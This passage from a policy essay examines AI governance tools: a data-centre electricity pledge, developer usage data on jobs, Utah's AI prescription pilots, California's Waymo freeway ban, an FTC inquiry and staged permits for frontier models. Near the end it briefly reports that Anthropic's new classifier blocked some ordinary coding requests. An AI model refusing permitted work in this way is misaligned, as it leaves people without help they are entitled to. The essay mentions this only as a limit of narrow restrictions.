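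Legislators could reduce these conflicts without publishing any secrets. They could separate the officials who test models from those who buy them, send the test results to the congressional committees that already receive classified briefings, and let a judge review restrictions in closed session. National security is therefore a strong argument for partnership in finding dangers, but a weaker one for letting the same officials decide privately how to respond.

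### A pledge on electricity bills

Data centres raise the economic question of who pays for their power. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades required. They also promised to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them. The remaining commitments concern local jobs and lending backup generators to the grid during shortages.

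The promise to pay regardless of use matters because utilities recover the cost of equipment over decades. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and a power plant for one data centre, expecting to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still has $375 million to recover, ignoring interest. Spread over 300,000 households, that comes to $1,250 each. Under the pledge, the data centre's owner would pay the $375 million instead.

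The pledge names no enforcer, sets no penalty and requires no reports. At the signing, Michael Kratsios told Trump that the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. But households can't tell from their bills whether a company kept its word, because fuel prices and storm repairs also affect what they pay. State utility commissions are better placed to check, because they approve electricity rates and can demand a utility's accounts. They can also approve a large-load tariff, a binding set of prices and terms for very big customers.

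Latitude Media reports that the pledge largely reflects tariffs that 25 utilities had already adopted or proposed. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy officials, points out that the pledge doesn't directly change state or federal policy, but considers it a useful guide for the people negotiating solutions. The pledge may have some influence on those negotiations, since a company that signed it would find it awkward to oppose a tariff requiring what it had promised. Utility commissions hold public hearings, so outsiders can see whether any signatory does so.

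In July, the administration added about 200 utilities, data-centre developers and states to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge now covers 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). That figure measures the signatories' share of the power supply, not household savings. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026) reported that Trump had earlier called the pledge "PR help" and that it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings. The consulting firm ICF expects growing demand to raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030.

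Electricity bills could rise even if every signatory kept its promise. If a data centre opens in 2027 and the power plant its owner has paid for opens in 2030, the data centre will draw on existing supply for three years, which pushes up the market price for everyone.

The House took up the same issue in September, passing the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill's core principle is that data centres using 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they require. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the principle but argues that it should cover other large users too. According to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026), analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and didn't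 expect the Senate to pass it before the midterm elections.

The vote suggests that members of both parties saw value in a binding rule even after the companies had promised to pay. Binding rules are also easier to justify here than in national security, because the regulators already exist, the accounts needn't be classified, and a commission can change the rates if it finds that households have paid too much.

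### What developers can tell governments about jobs

Developers also have information about work that no government collects. Anthropic, for example, has published an Economic Index since 2025 that sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by work task. Data like this can show which tasks people use AI for, how quickly that is changing, and whether they ask for help or delegate the whole task. Official statistics take much longer to show such changes.

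Usage data can't show what happened to the workers, though. Suppose an AI system handles half the queries at a call centre with 100 employees. If the number of queries stays the same, the company needs only 50 of them. If AI makes the service cheaper and the number of queries doubles, the company still needs all 100. The developer's records would show twice as much AI use in the second case, even though nobody lost a job. The records also leave out people who use a rival's model and graduates whom a company never hired.

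Statistical agencies could study AI's effect on jobs by combining government payroll tax and unemployment insurance records with developers' usage figures, if developers supplied those figures by occupation and region. A voluntary arrangement would be a sensible way to start, since nobody yet knows which figures are most useful. But a developer could stop sharing when the numbers became embarrassing, and each company could define a "task" differently. A reporting law could require the same figures from every developer and require agencies to keep them confidential, as they already do with other business data.

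Neither partnership nor regulation of frontier models would do much for someone who has lost a job. That person needs income or retraining, and legislators have to fund both.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Consumer protection offers better examples of how to combine legal rules with the ability to adjust them. In Utah, state rules allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule like this for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the waiver.

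Nolla Health has such an agreement for an AI system that prescribes topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of review. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample every week. The state office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes different stages, in which two doctors approve each early prescription, reviews then become weekly, and monthly audits later cover at least 10 percent of cases.

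In the state's version, the pilot moves forward based on results rather than a fixed schedule. Doctors must agree with at least 95 percent of the system's decisions, and the system must not have missed any case it should have blocked or passed to a doctor. The company must report a serious failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

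Larger stages reveal rarer mistakes. If the system made a harmful error in 1 of every 100 prescriptions, the chance of seeing none would be 37 percent among the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1 percent among the first 500. This assumes one prescription per patient and doctors who recognise every error. But if the rate were 1 in 10,000, the first 500 patients would probably include no errors, so sampling has to continue.

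The terms of these agreements do change. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal. But the office has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. It also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than the original 250 in total, before that group can move to lighter review. The board has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

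It's too early to call the programme a success. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office's duties include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it has a reason to want its pilots to work. It publishes the agreements, so outsiders can check its decisions against them. Nolla's signed agreement (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm to patients. But a state can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

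### Waymo's freeway ban

Companies also need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars on public roads or carry passengers in them. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

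The DMV had already imposed milder restrictions after similar incidents on May 18, and Waymo had made corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. When the problem came back, the DMV escalated, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The ban doesn't affect Waymo's service on city streets, and the DMV will lift it once Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

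The DMV acted within six days and needed no new law. But the milder measures had failed to keep the cars away from road workers, who faced the same danger again in November.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Utah and California were adjusting permissions that the companies needed to operate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has no such permission to adjust. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

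In mid-October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

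These demands are compulsory, so the FTC may learn things that companies never told CAISI. The agency also doesn't have to decide whether a model counts as "frontier" or wait for Congress to define an incident. But the law fits some AI harms badly. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by OpenAI's models but wasn't a customer misled by OpenAI's advertising. A deception case also depends on what a company promised, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, as they do under SB 53. Under this general power, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence and has to obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

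The FTC's independence is another concern. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which also negotiates with developers over the White House accord. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and it is the only company the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony. That is weak evidence of unfair treatment, because the FTC also sent OpenAI a demand for documents and said people at other AI companies had received demands to testify.

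### What a frontier regulator could copy

Utah and California both start with a binding rule that bars companies from prescribing drugs or running driverless cars without permission. Officials then widen or narrow the permission as evidence comes in. A frontier AI regulator could likewise let a company release a new model first to a few organisations, then to a limited number of customers and finally to everyone. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began this way, but nobody published what the company had to show before moving to the next stage. Utah does publish its conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions made by Legion, another company that renews prescriptions, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

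Narrow restrictions would also be useful. The export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models completely offline. A regulator with permit powers like the DMV's could have suspended only the function that worried it, such as analysing code for security flaws. This would work only if the developer could reliably separate that function from harmless ones, but Anthropic's new classifier also blocked some ordinary coding requests.

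California's testing permits may be the most relevant model. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the November order covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its public service permit. A driverless test puts other road users at risk before the product is on sale. OpenAI's tests likewise put Hugging Face at risk, but OpenAI needed no permit to run them. A law could require a permit for experiments that combine strong hacking ability, reduced safeguards and any possible route to the internet. This requirement would slow some safety research, including the kind that AISI does, so each permit would have to cover a series of experiments rather than just one.

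Other features wouldn't transfer. Congress or a state would have to require developers to get permission to release a model before officials could adjust the terms of that permission. An acne system does one job, and a doctor can judge from a photograph whether it chose the right cream. Evaluators have no comparable way to grade how much a frontier model, which does thousands of jobs, would help someone build a weapon, and they couldn't wait for 500 real attempts. Utah's office demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo, and no small pilot could supply enough for the worst risks.

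Staged permission also depends on the regulator being able to go back a stage. The DMV can keep Waymo's cars on city streets until they are safe on freeways. But no regulator can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so publishing the weights would have to be the last stage.
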